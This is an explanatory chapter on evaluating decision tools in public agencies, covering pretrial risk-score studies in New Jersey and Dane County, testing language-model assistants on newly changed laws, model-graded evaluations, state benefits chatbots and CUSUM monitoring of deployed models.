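Go back to the month when the county bought its model. Until then, staff rechecked 200 applications drawn at random and caught about 32 of the 160 wrong payments, so 128 went out. Suppose that a state law simplified the form in every county on the day the model started, and that only 60 wrong payments a month go out afterwards. The county could try to isolate the model's effect in several ways:

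| Comparison | What it involves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Compare the months on either side of the start date | Nothing else changed |
| Interrupted time series | Use years of monthly figures to predict what would have happened next, then compare the real figures with the prediction | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time |
| Difference-in-differences | Subtract the change in a county that did not get the model | Without the model, both counties would have changed by the same amount |
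| Staggered introduction | Start the model in a few counties at a time, ideally in random order, and compare them with those still waiting | Counties don't change their practice while they wait |
| Randomised scores | Score every application, but show staff the scores for a random half | Seeing some scores doesn't change how staff handle the other applications |

The new form spoils the first two comparisons because it arrived on the same day as the model. Kannan and colleagues had a similar problem with Chicago's hit rates, which rose after 2015 while other parts of the inspection programme were changing too. But a neighbouring county that got the new form and went on rechecking at random makes a difference-in-differences possible, like the comparison suggested earlier for Denver:

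| Wrong payments going out per 1,000 applications | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with the model | 128 | 60 | −68 |
| Neighbour without it | 136 | 104 | −32 |
| Difference | | | −36 |

The neighbour's fall of 32 is an estimate of the new form's effect, which leaves 36 for the model. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall of 68 to the model.

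The answer depends on whether the two counties would otherwise have changed by the same number or the same proportion. Suppose the neighbour had fallen from 64 to 48, a drop of 16, or a quarter. Without the model, the county's 128 would then have fallen to 112 if the number was the same or to 96 if the proportion was, so the model's effect would be 52 or 36 respectively.

The estimate of 36 is also imprecise. With one month of applications from each county before and after, its margin of error is about 38, even if auditors examine every application. Six months on each side would cut the margin to about 16. And if the county got a new supervisor when it got the model, the estimate of the model's effect would include the supervisor's effect too.

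The comparison group can be a group of people instead of a place. In June 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to give more weight to defendants' risk scores, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Liu and colleagues describe a study of the law by Albright, who found that judges had previously released Black and white defendants without money bail at almost the same rate. Judges became more lenient after the law, but the increase was 25% smaller for Black defendants, even after adjusting for changes in individual judges' behaviour over time. The comparison suggests that the law benefited white defendants more, but we can't tell from it how lenient judges would have been to either group without the law.

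### New Jersey changed everything at once

On 1 January 2017, New Jersey almost entirely stopped using money bail and began giving police and judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which New Mexico also uses. On the same day, it allowed judges to detain people without bail, started monitoring some released defendants and set time limits for prosecutors and courts.

Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, studied the reform for the research organisation MDRC, with funding from Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA. They used an interrupted time series, predicting each month of 2017 from monthly figures for January 2009 to June 2016. They left out the second half of 2016 because some counties were already piloting parts of the reform and courts were training their staff.

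Police made 15,264 arrests in July 2017, about 2,200 fewer than predicted, and almost all of the drop was in minor offences. The cases that reached court were therefore more serious on average, which could have hidden a fall in detention, so the team looked separately at people facing more serious charges, whose number had hardly changed. After judges set final release conditions, 7.3% of these defendants were in detention, compared with a predicted 21.9%.

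That 67% fall overstates the drop in time spent in jail, because under the old system some defendants who at first couldn't pay bail got out later. Among people arrested on serious charges in July 2017, 8.5% spent at least 30 days in jail, about a third below the predicted 13.1%.

The evidence that the reform as a whole reduced detention is fairly strong. Trends before the reform had been stable for years, and detention fell significantly in 20 of the state's 21 counties. The main rival explanation for the drop in arrests was that police in Newark were stopping and searching fewer people after a federal complaint. The pattern was similar when the team left out Newark's county.

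But the design can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because they all started on the same day. Ending money bail could have freed many defendants even if no judge had ever seen a score. Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 63% of serious cases in which police had booked the defendant into jail, but nobody knows how often they would have matched if judges hadn't seen the recommendations. Judges kept their discretion after the reform, though they could detain someone only if a prosecutor asked. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the 67% fall as following New Jersey's decision to replace that discretion with an algorithm. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that risk tools often arrive with other reforms, which makes the tools' effects hard to isolate.

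A later rule change offers a better chance to isolate the score's effect. Until May 2017, the guidelines let police seek to book someone into jail at a PSA score of 4 or higher. The attorney general then lowered that threshold to 3. In the second half of the year, the share of serious cases in which police sought to book someone rose back towards its old level. Anderson and colleagues think the new threshold may be the reason, though the courts also tightened their list of charges for which the tool recommends detention. A researcher could compare people whose higher score was exactly 3 with those who scored 1 or 2, before and after May, since the new threshold directly affected only the first group. Police didn't have to calculate a score before releasing someone, so the researcher would need to fill in missing scores from criminal records.

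### Dane County hid half the scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment that Dane County, Wisconsin, ran with the same tool. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court employees calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got a printout of the scores and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail only if the case number was even. Bail law, court practice and the judges were the same for cases with and without the printout, so any difference beyond chance must come from showing it.

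The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each for two years. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), describes modest changes in decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But outcomes were almost the same in the two halves of the experiment. Police arrested or cited 28% of defendants in the first half for new offences and 27% in the second, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness.

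Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where missed-court rates rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would stay out of trouble if they had to pay bail but not otherwise. Even among those with a score of 5, the printout led judges to require bail from only 13 more defendants in every 100. If those 13 were typical, fewer than one of them would have behaved differently, so even a perfect score could have achieved very little through bail.

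Randomisation also gets around part of the selective-labels problem, because the two halves should contain equal shares of people who would stay out of trouble without bail, apart from chance. The early data from Imai and colleagues, on 1,891 first arrests, show how this helps:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released without bail, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% |
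| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When judges saw the score, they released 0.7 percentage points more of the people who would stay out of trouble, and so required unnecessary bail from 0.7 points fewer. They also released 1.1 points fewer people who went on to offend. In total they made about 1.7 points fewer mistakes, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so there is no good evidence of improvement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops this method and reaches the same conclusion with slightly updated data. Its analysis also indicates that simply following the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving judges to decide.

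The same data show why New Jersey's 63% agreement rate is weak evidence that the recommendations influenced judges. Judges in Dane County agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and in about 76% when they could.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This is plausible if defendants don't know whether the judge has a printout, but not if the judge tells them that their score marks them as dangerous. New Jersey's judges read the scores aloud in court, so the assumption would be doubtful there.

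Judges who see the score in half their cases may also start to think about the other half in the same terms, which would make the two halves look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind (2025)* uses the Dane County data to simulate how different ways of assigning cases would change the estimated effect on decisions. An agency could instead give the scores to some staff and not others, but with six caseworkers, one unusually careful person could account for most of the difference between the groups.

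### What the experiment can't transfer

In a sister experiment in Utah, showing judges the PSA had a different effect on their decisions. The judges there were much stricter than the tool, and they decided from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges required cash bail against the PSA's advice in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see it and 46.1% when they could. In Dane County, when the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually stricter. The effect of showing a score therefore depends on what staff would have done without it, so a rule that changes their habits could change the tool's effect even if the tool stays the same.

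Dane County randomised only whether judges saw the scores. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) points out that a fixed formula turned each defendant's record into a recommendation. For most defendants, the tool recommended cash bail if the score for missing court or for new crime was 5 or more. None of these defendants got that recommendation if their highest score was 4, so the experiment can't directly show what would happen if the county lowered the threshold. The formula has changed since the trial began, so the experiment partly describes an older version of the system.

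### When decisions change the outcomes

An agency that can't run an experiment may instead check whether the model still predicts well. This is risky when decisions affect the outcome. In the cancer example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model stayed accurate because its use steered treatment away from the patients who needed it.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a made-up employment office. It has 100 jobseekers with recent work experience, of whom 60 would find a job without a training course and 70 with one. It also has 100 without recent experience, of whom 30 would find a job without a course and 50 with one. A model gives the first group a higher chance of finding work. Here are two ways the office might use it:

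| | People who find work | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **Office A:** everyone gets a course | 120 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only those with experience do | 100 | 0.70 |
| **Office B:** nobody gets a course | 90 | 0.65 |
| After the model, only those without experience do | 110 | 0.55 |

A manager who watches only the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people, could keep a harmful system and withdraw a useful one. Office A might cut its courses and save the remaining places for people with good prospects. If twenty fewer people then find work, all of them from the group that lost its courses, the AUC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. Office B might use its courses to help people who the model predicted would not find work. If twenty more of them find work as a result, the AUC falls.

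Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise or fall in AUC can reveal harm or benefit if we also know who got treatment before and whether the outcome is good or bad. But their proof covers a simple case in which nothing else changes, and here the rule has changed too.

Good calibration isn't a reliable sign of success either. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after an agency starts using it only if staff kept making the same decisions or the decisions they changed had no effect on the outcome. In Office B, the model still predicts that 30% of people without experience will find work, but the courses have raised the share who do to 50%.

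Monitoring outcomes directly is better, but in a before-and-after comparison, a general trend or another reform can look like the model's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial in which randomly chosen carers get access to the model and others don't. Hiding scores for some cases also gives the agency outcomes that the score could not have influenced, which it can use to check the model's accuracy or train a new version.

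### Treating the model as a change of practice

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, argue that introducing a decision system is a change of practice, which an agency should evaluate like any other. They divide the process into steps. The agency changes its practice (Z), for example by showing staff a score (R). Staff or software turn the score into a category such as "high risk" (Ŷ), someone makes a decision (D), and an outcome follows (Y). Even an accurate model can fail to help at any of these steps.

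Each kind of study covers only some steps. A test of accuracy compares R with Y, and Albright's Kentucky study estimates the effect of Z on D. The Dane County experiment measured the effect of Z on both D and Y, so its disappointing result is more useful. Judges responded somewhat to the score, but their changed decisions had no detectable effect on behaviour. Redesigning the printout to make judges follow it more closely would probably have achieved little. Help with getting to court might have achieved more, though the experiment didn't test that.

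Raji and colleagues point out that agencies rarely keep the data to follow this whole chain. New York City has published a detailed evaluation of its pretrial tool's accuracy, but not of how judges' decisions vary with its scores. The framework doesn't supply the missing data, and the paper doesn't test whether agencies that use it get better results. The paper also gives little guidance on how to separate the model's effects from those of a legal reform that arrives at the same time, as in New Jersey.

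The county could do this by continuing to choose half of its rechecks at random while the rule changes. It would split its 1,000 monthly applications into two random halves and recheck 100 in each, using the model's ranking in one half and a random draw in the other. This is what it would find before and after the change of forms in the earlier example of concept shift:

| Wrong payments found in 100 rechecks | Old forms | New forms |
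|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 40 | 15 |
| Chosen at random | 16 | 27 |

The random row shows that errors have become more common under the new forms. The model used to find 24 more errors than random selection and now finds 12 fewer. The margin of error on the 12 is about 11, so one month of data would be just enough to show that the model had become worse than chance.

Part of the rise from 16 to 27 could still be due to staff becoming stricter. To check this, the county could ask them to decide some old files again under the old rules, without showing them the earlier verdicts. If they found no more errors than before, stricter checking would be an unlikely explanation.

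Reserving some rechecks for random selection means the county catches fewer wrong payments while the model is working well. Under the old forms, it would catch 56 a month instead of 80, so it might prefer to reserve a smaller share and wait longer for an answer.

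## How can a language-model assistant be tested on a rule that has just taken effect?

The county can't tell whether its scoring model is right about an application until an auditor examines the payment. An assistant that answers tenants' questions about rent support is easier to check, because the right answer comes from the text of the rule. Staff can write test questions as soon as the council publishes a new rule, before anyone applies under it.

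Staff still have little evidence of what people will ask about the new rule, how they will word their questions, or what they will do with the answers. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and the county's records won't show the mistake. In the United States, she would probably have no remedy either. According to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), courts generally don't hold an agency to wrong advice from its staff and would probably treat its chatbot the same way.

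### Old training, old documents and mixed dates

A language model learns from text that its developers collected before a cut-off date, so it can't have learned a law passed later. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German laws that changed after two models' cut-off dates. This table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion, and how often its reasoning got full marks:

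| Source of the answer | ChatGPT-5.1, conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Laws in force on the relevant date | 83% | 46–50% | 83–87% | 50–51% |

Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so the results in the first row are no better than guessing. When asked to answer from memory, ChatGPT never declined and Claude declined 22 times. Newer models may well have these amendments in their training data, but they will have the same gap for any law passed after they were trained.

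Assistants can make mistakes on a rule even years after it changes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on Indian contract law. They scored 80% to 100% on long-settled topics such as offer and acceptance, but only 50% to 70% on a topic that a 2018 law had changed. That topic had only ten cases, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. The result therefore only weakly suggests that older case law leads assistants to miss newer rules.

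Agencies usually try to keep an assistant current by giving it a searchable collection of documents, called an index. Avoiding outdated answers then depends on whoever maintains the index. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), researchers set up a food-assistance helper that relied on a PDF of Indiana's policy manual. An assistant built this way will follow the old manual until someone replaces the file.

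In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax rules that applied on particular past dates. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% when they could read only today's tax code, and 98.3% when they had an index that held dated versions of each provision. The first two scores are low partly by design, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed in earlier trials, and today's code contains the answer to only one of them. The third score is more informative. With a dated index, models can answer nearly every question whose answer is a single figure in a single provision, although the German reasoning scores suggest that the index helps much less with harder questions.

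A Thai test found a far smaller effect. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 models the facts of real court cases, along with the relevant law either as it stood on the day of the decision or as it stands now. In a 2014 case, a court refused a dead woman's sister a social security payment because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that read the current text wrongly awarded her the money.

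Reading the current version of an amended law lowered the model's score by an average of 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The score fell by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule itself and didn't fall where it had changed only the wording. The effect was probably small because the scale also rewards reasoning that the amendment didn't affect. Counting the laws the model cited correctly didn't reveal the problem, because the section number was the same in both versions.

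Both studies test old cases against new law, whereas an agency that has not updated its index has new cases and old law. The mismatch is similar, but the size of the effect could differ.

Around the start date, the index may contain both the old and new versions of a rule. Cymbler and colleagues describe three further errors that could then occur, though they didn't test them. An assistant might apply a law that has passed but not yet taken effect, choose the wrong version when someone asks about the rule before a certain reform, or describe only one version when someone asks what changed. Software that searches for similar wording can barely tell the versions apart. For example, France cut its standard corporate tax rate in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, and each rate appeared in the same numbered article. The remedy is to store each version's start and end dates and search only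 the versions in force on the date the question concerns.

Related documents can also confuse an assistant. SNAP's work-rule exception for veterans ended on 4 July 2025, but the grace period for states' payment errors ran until 1 November. An assistant that read about this grace period might tell a veteran that the exception also lasted until November.

### A test built from one change

Prior and colleagues describe a German rule change that is simple enough to show how a test works. A tenant who wants to object to a landlord's notice to leave used to need a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, "text form" has been enough, which means a readable message in a lasting form that names the sender. A test of this one change could include these questions:

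| Is the tenant's objection valid? | Old rule | New rule | Right answer | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent on 20 February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | The assistant still uses the old rule |
| Email sent on 20 November 2024 | No | Yes | No | It applies the new rule to the past |
| Email sent on 31 December 2024 | No | Yes | No | It has the wrong start date |
| Email sent on 1 January 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | It has the wrong start date |
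| Signed letter sent on 20 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The update has damaged an answer that used to be right |
| Phone call on 20 February 2025 | No | No | No | It thinks that any objection now counts |
| Email on 20 February 2025 that doesn't name the sender | No | No | No | It has missed a condition of the new rule |

Staff should also ask about a tenant who received the notice in December and sent an email in January. Prior and colleagues base their answer on the version of the rule in force when the tenant objects, which would make this email valid. A lawyer should still check for transitional rules before the case goes into the test.

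The first two questions form a matched pair, which is best counted as correct only if both answers are right. Over 20 such pairs, an assistant that always applied the old rule would score 50% on the 40 individual questions, which could be mistaken for partial knowledge, and 0% on pairs. One that always applied the new rule would get the same two scores.

The test also needs a balance of "yes" and "no" as correct answers, or an assistant could do well by giving the same answer every time. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses two questions for each of 50 US government benefits, one about somebody who qualifies and one about somebody who doesn't. It tests whether the way the asker writes changes the answer. An agency could test this too, by asking each question in official language and in the words of a worried tenant.

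A language model can draft questions, but people have to check them. Legal experts rejected 385 of the 697 questions a model wrote for the German study. In some, the amendment had changed only the wording of the law, and in others the tenant or taxpayer would have got the same result under either version. These questions are useful as controls, but they can't show whether an assistant knows the new rule.

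Tests also go out of date. After two years, about 2.3% of the legal citations in the Thai team's previous test no longer matched current law. The team checked 53 legal tests from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded whether a model had used the right version of the law. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a paper on a Chinese legal model, handled outdated answers in an older test by adding "as of September 2023" to the questions. This makes the scoring fair, but members of the public rarely include a date, so an agency should also test undated questions.

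### Rules written as code

Working out answers by hand is slow when a rule involves sums of money. An agency can instead write the old and new rules as two short programs and compute the answers. Suppose the county used to accept two-person households with monthly wages of up to $3,000. The new limit is $3,400, but overtime now counts:

old rule: eligible if wages ≤ 3,000

new rule: eligible if wages + overtime ≤ 3,400

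| Wages | Overtime | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,900 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| $3,200 | $200 | No | Yes |
| $3,200 | $201 | No | No |
| $3,000 | $401 | Yes | No |

The second and third households are on either side of the new limit. The fourth loses its support even though the limit went up, so an assistant that knows only that the limit is higher would get this case wrong. The county can run both programs on last year's applications and pick out every household whose answer changes. Questions based on those households will be more realistic than invented ones, provided the old files recorded overtime.

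Researchers have built larger systems on the same principle. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes software that checks whether food-assistance decisions in California comply with the state's rule manual. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces BeNYfits, a test in which a model must question a person to find out which of several overlapping benefits they qualify for. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 35.7 out of 100 on the test. The paper proposes having a model write a program to guide the conversation.

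A mistake in the code affects every answer that depends on it, so two people should each write the program from the legal text independently and compare results on the same households. Where the results differ, the text may be ambiguous. Code is also little help with phrases such as "good cause", which require judgment about individual cases.

### Scores on food-assistance questions

The largest of these tests on SNAP is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). It contains 459 scenarios, and policy experts have checked its 2,931 criteria for a good answer. Published scores come from a random sample of 230 scenarios. In some versions of the test, a second model plays the person asking for help so the assistant can ask follow-up questions. On 12 October 2026, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria.

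Vals AI revised the test after its first release, and the average scores changed considerably:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no web search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| One reply with web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no web search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

The benefit of a conversation over a single reply rose from 7 points to 24. An agency comparing its assistant before and after a rule change therefore needs to use the same test and scoring method both times.

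Models did somewhat worse on parts of SNAP's new law. They met 51.7% of the criteria on citizenship and immigration status, but that figure comes from only six scenarios. On work requirements they met 59.6%, slightly above the overall average. Vals AI suspects that public discussion of the work rules gave the models more to learn from. The test didn't include the same questions under the old law, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the change.

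One scenario shows why the text of the federal rule may not be enough. Someone in Missouri asks how long unspent benefits stay on a card. States can remove them either 274 days after each payment or after the card has gone unused for 274 days, and Missouri does the first. The assistant explained both options, said it couldn't find out which one Missouri used, and advised planning for the stricter one. This answer met only three of the five criteria. An agency's own assistant could do better if staff added the agency's internal instructions to the index.

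A model's progress on questions about a settled rule is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question about SNAP's asset limits to about 45 models and found that newer models did much better. The question is hard because states differ. All applicants in Texas face a limit, but most in California don't (Willison, 2025). Models have had years to learn that difference, but they will have had no time to learn a rule that starts on Monday.

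### Letting another model grade the answers

People can't grade thousands of long answers every time the agency updates its assistant, so both the German test and Vals AI used a language model as the grader. Cymbler and colleagues object that a grader may share the assistant's outdated knowledge and accept an old figure as correct. They instead used software that checks each answer for the right article number and the right amount. This removes the grader's judgment, but the scores can still mislead. The question already contained the article number in 84% of cases, so models answering from memory got about half of the available credit even though only 3% of their answers were fully correct.

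The evidence on this objection is fairly reassuring. Prior and colleagues gave their grader a reference answer based on the right version of the law, and had a legal expert independently score 192 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the grader and the expert was 0.75 overall and 0.82 on the recently changed laws. It was lower, at 0.59 to 0.64, for answers from memory or web search, which were also the most likely to be wrong. The grader and the expert also agreed less often on whether an answer cited the right provisions than on whether its conclusion was right.

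Vals AI's grader agreed with experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. It failed 15 that the experts passed and passed 7 that they failed, so it was too strict on balance. It passed about 82% of the criteria that the experts passed and 17.5% of those they failed. If the same rates held for every model, the earlier formula for estimating a base rate from flagged applications would correct a measured score of 68% to about 79%. But this correction is very rough because the counts come from only 20 answers by one model. A better method would be to have experts grade a random sample of the agency's own test answers and use those grades to correct the total, as the county did with its audits.

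### What happened with real government chatbots

Ho and colleagues tested the chatbots that 25 US states offered for questions about unemployment benefits. Most of these chatbots used preset answers. Fourteen gave useful help with how to apply, eight with which documents to bring, and six with whether someone who had quit for health reasons could qualify. New Jersey's chatbot answered the question about documents with a notice that federal pandemic benefits had ended, although they had ended years earlier. A reader might have concluded that no benefits were available.

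Ho and colleagues put eleven harder questions to the five state chatbots that used generative AI. Indiana's and Mississippi's got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. The chatbots mostly did well on questions about reasons for leaving a job and made mistakes with numbers and dates. Florida's correctly explained that a worker's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times their earnings in the best quarter. It then answered that $7,000 was too little for someone who earned $3,000 in their best quarter, although $4,500 would have been enough. A coded version of the rule would have caught this error.

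A chatbot can misstate a rule even when it has the right document. In an August 2024 test, Indiana's chatbot misstated when a worker must have earned $2,500, though its answer linked to the handbook that contained the correct rule. In a second round, in July 2025, it answered ten of eleven questions correctly, and its only mistake was to say that claimants must complete three job-search activities a week instead of two. With so few questions, that score is compatible with a true accuracy from 62% to 98%.

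New York City's chatbot made more serious errors. It told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal rent vouchers and suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

### The Stanford evaluation cycle

Ho and colleagues at Stanford propose a cycle for agencies that want to introduce a chatbot. The agency first measures its existing service, including the number and subject of calls and the accuracy of staff's answers. The US tax agency, the IRS, records calls and reviews a random sample. In 2023 its staff answered 91.4% of questions about tax law correctly. There are no public figures on the accuracy of call centres or chatbots for SNAP and unemployment benefits.

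Next, the agency chooses a tool that suits the problem. If most callers want to know the status of a claim, a simple web page may help more than a chatbot. The agency then pilots the tool with a small, representative group of users, reviews a random sample of the chatbot's answers and keeps measuring its call centre. The agency needs a contract that allows this testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI company whose draft licence prohibited a law school from carrying out any "test or review" of its product, until the school had the clause removed.

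The comparison between staff and chatbot has to allow for the kinds of questions each receives. In this made-up example, the chatbot is more accurate on both kinds of question but has the lower overall score:

| | Status questions | Eligibility questions | Share about eligibility | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 95% | 80% | 20% | 92% |
| Chatbot | 97% | 84% | 70% | 88% |

Call numbers can also be misleading. Suppose 15,000 people have questions each month but only 10,000 call. If a chatbot answers the other 5,000, the number of calls stays the same even though more people get help. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at completed applications, approvals and appeals, and asking users how much they trust the answers. The same error rate does more harm if people trust a chatbot more than they trust staff.

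The cycle needs adjusting when a rule changes. Last year's accuracy figures for staff are no longer a fair comparison, because staff are learning the new rule too. The agency should give staff and the chatbot the same test questions in the first week, then review a random sample of real conversations and add any unexpected questions to the test. It can also expect more calls simply because the rule is new, so a rise in calls isn't evidence against the chatbot.

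What people do with the answers remains the hardest thing to measure. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. But a tenant may give up after a doubtful answer that a caseworker could look up. The county could ask users for permission to contact them, then phone a random sample of those who were told they didn't qualify. Staff could check whether the answer was right and whether the person had applied anyway.

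## When should the agency keep, limit or withdraw the system?

After a rule change, results arrive a few at a time, and a manager has to decide every week whether they are bad enough to act on. Suppose the county that pays rent support rechecks 12 randomly chosen low-scoring applications a week. About 10% of these payments were wrong under the old forms, and 30% are wrong under the new ones. The manager wants to notice the increase quickly, but doesn't want to drop a good model because of one unlucky week.

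### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. That may be tolerable for a single test, but a manager who tests each week's results separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks, and a 93% chance in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Pooling all the results so far and retesting them every week lowers the chance of a false alarm, because each test uses mostly the same data as the last one. But the chance still reaches about 32% after 50 tests and keeps rising as long as the tests go on.

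The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 52 tests, each gets about 0.1%, so the county would raise an alarm only if at least 6 of a week's 12 payments were wrong. False alarms become rare, but if the true rate rose to 30%, the alarm would take 8.5 weeks on average. Each test uses only that week's payments, so four fairly bad weeks in a row would not raise an alarm.

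### Keeping a running total

A CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", carries the evidence over from one week to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The county expects 1.2 wrong payments in 12 if the rate is still 10%, and 3.6 if it has risen to 30%. It picks a number in between, here 2, and updates a total every week:

new total = max(0, old total + wrong payments − 2)

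In normal weeks the total stays near zero. The county raises an alarm when it reaches 5. Here is one possible run:

| Week | Wrong payments in 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 (new forms start) | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the end of the fourth week under the new forms, though no single week looked alarming. On average, the chart compares like this with a rule that looks at one week at a time:

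| True share of wrong payments | Alarm if 5 or more of a week's 12 are wrong | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 20% chance of a false alarm in a year | 5% chance of a false alarm in a year |
| 20% | 14 weeks to an alarm | 10 weeks to an alarm |
| 30% | 3.6 weeks to an alarm | 3.6 weeks to an alarm |

These delays apply only if staff finish each recheck within the week. If auditors need six weeks to examine a file, every alarm comes six weeks later.

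A confidence sequence is another way to look at results every week without extra false alarms. It gives a new range after every result, and the ranges are wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. One simple version keeps every rate p that satisfies this condition, where k is the number of wrong payments among n files:

(n + 1) × P(exactly k wrong in n, if the true rate is p) > 0.05

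In the run above, staff found 13 wrong payments in 48 files after the forms changed. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of finding exactly 13 would be about 0.05%. Multiplying that by 49 gives 0.024, so the sequence rules out 10% in the same week as the CUSUM alarm, with a range of 11% to 49%. The Wilson interval for the same data is 17% to 41%, but it is valid only if the county had planned to check the results only once, after 48 files.

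The confidence sequence gives an estimate as well as an alarm, and it suits a rule change because the agency knows the start date. But it reacts slowly to problems that begin later. After a year of normal results, several bad weeks would barely move the average, whereas the CUSUM total would start from near zero and respond as quickly as it would have in the first weeks. An agency that expects people to adapt gradually to a new rule should therefore keep a CUSUM chart too.

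### Monitoring a model that affects the outcomes

Both methods can give misleading results when staff act on a score and prevent the outcome it predicted. The county's phone calls to high scorers would have this effect. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician who sees a high score may book a follow-up appointment that prevents the patient's return.

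One study simulated patients whose risk suddenly changed after the 500th patient, then compared ways of detecting the change. One chart tracked how often the model's predictions were right overall, another tracked this separately for each group of patients, and a third tracked whether the predicted risks were too extreme. The study tested each chart with clinicians choosing the treatment and with treatment assigned partly at random. Every chart was set to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

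A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected everybody, though this was partly because its figures had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other simulations, it was among the slowest.

The chart for extreme predictions was consistently the best of those that allowed for treatment. For a patient with a predicted risk above 50%, it adds

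predicted risk − outcome − tolerance

to a running total, where the outcome is 1 if the patient returns and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a lower risk, it adds the outcome minus the predicted risk minus the tolerance, which was 2 percentage points. The chart keeps totals for several groups and start dates and raises an alarm if any of them gets too large.

This chart worked about as well without random treatment as with it, so it is attractive to an agency that can't randomise. But the model has to predict a separate risk for each treatment, and the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. An alarm can also mean that the model was never well calibrated for some small group, so an agency should check calibration in small groups before the rule changes. The evidence comes from one simulated case, and Feng and colleagues recommend that each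 agency run its own simulation.

If the county phones high scorers to go through their paperwork, its model would need to make one prediction for people who get a call and another for people who don't, which few public models do. The county could instead leave a few randomly chosen high scorers off the call list and monitor them.

### An alarm only when something better exists

A correct alarm can still lead the county to drop a model it should keep. When it ended its penalty for late reporting, wrong payments doubled but the model still ranked applications correctly. What matters for the decision is whether staff could find more errors by choosing different applications:

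| | Old rules | Penalty dropped | Forms changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong payments in a month | 160 | 320 | 270 |
| Found by rechecking 200 high scorers | 80 | 124 | 30 |
| Found by rechecking 200 low scorers | 20 | 43 | 60 |

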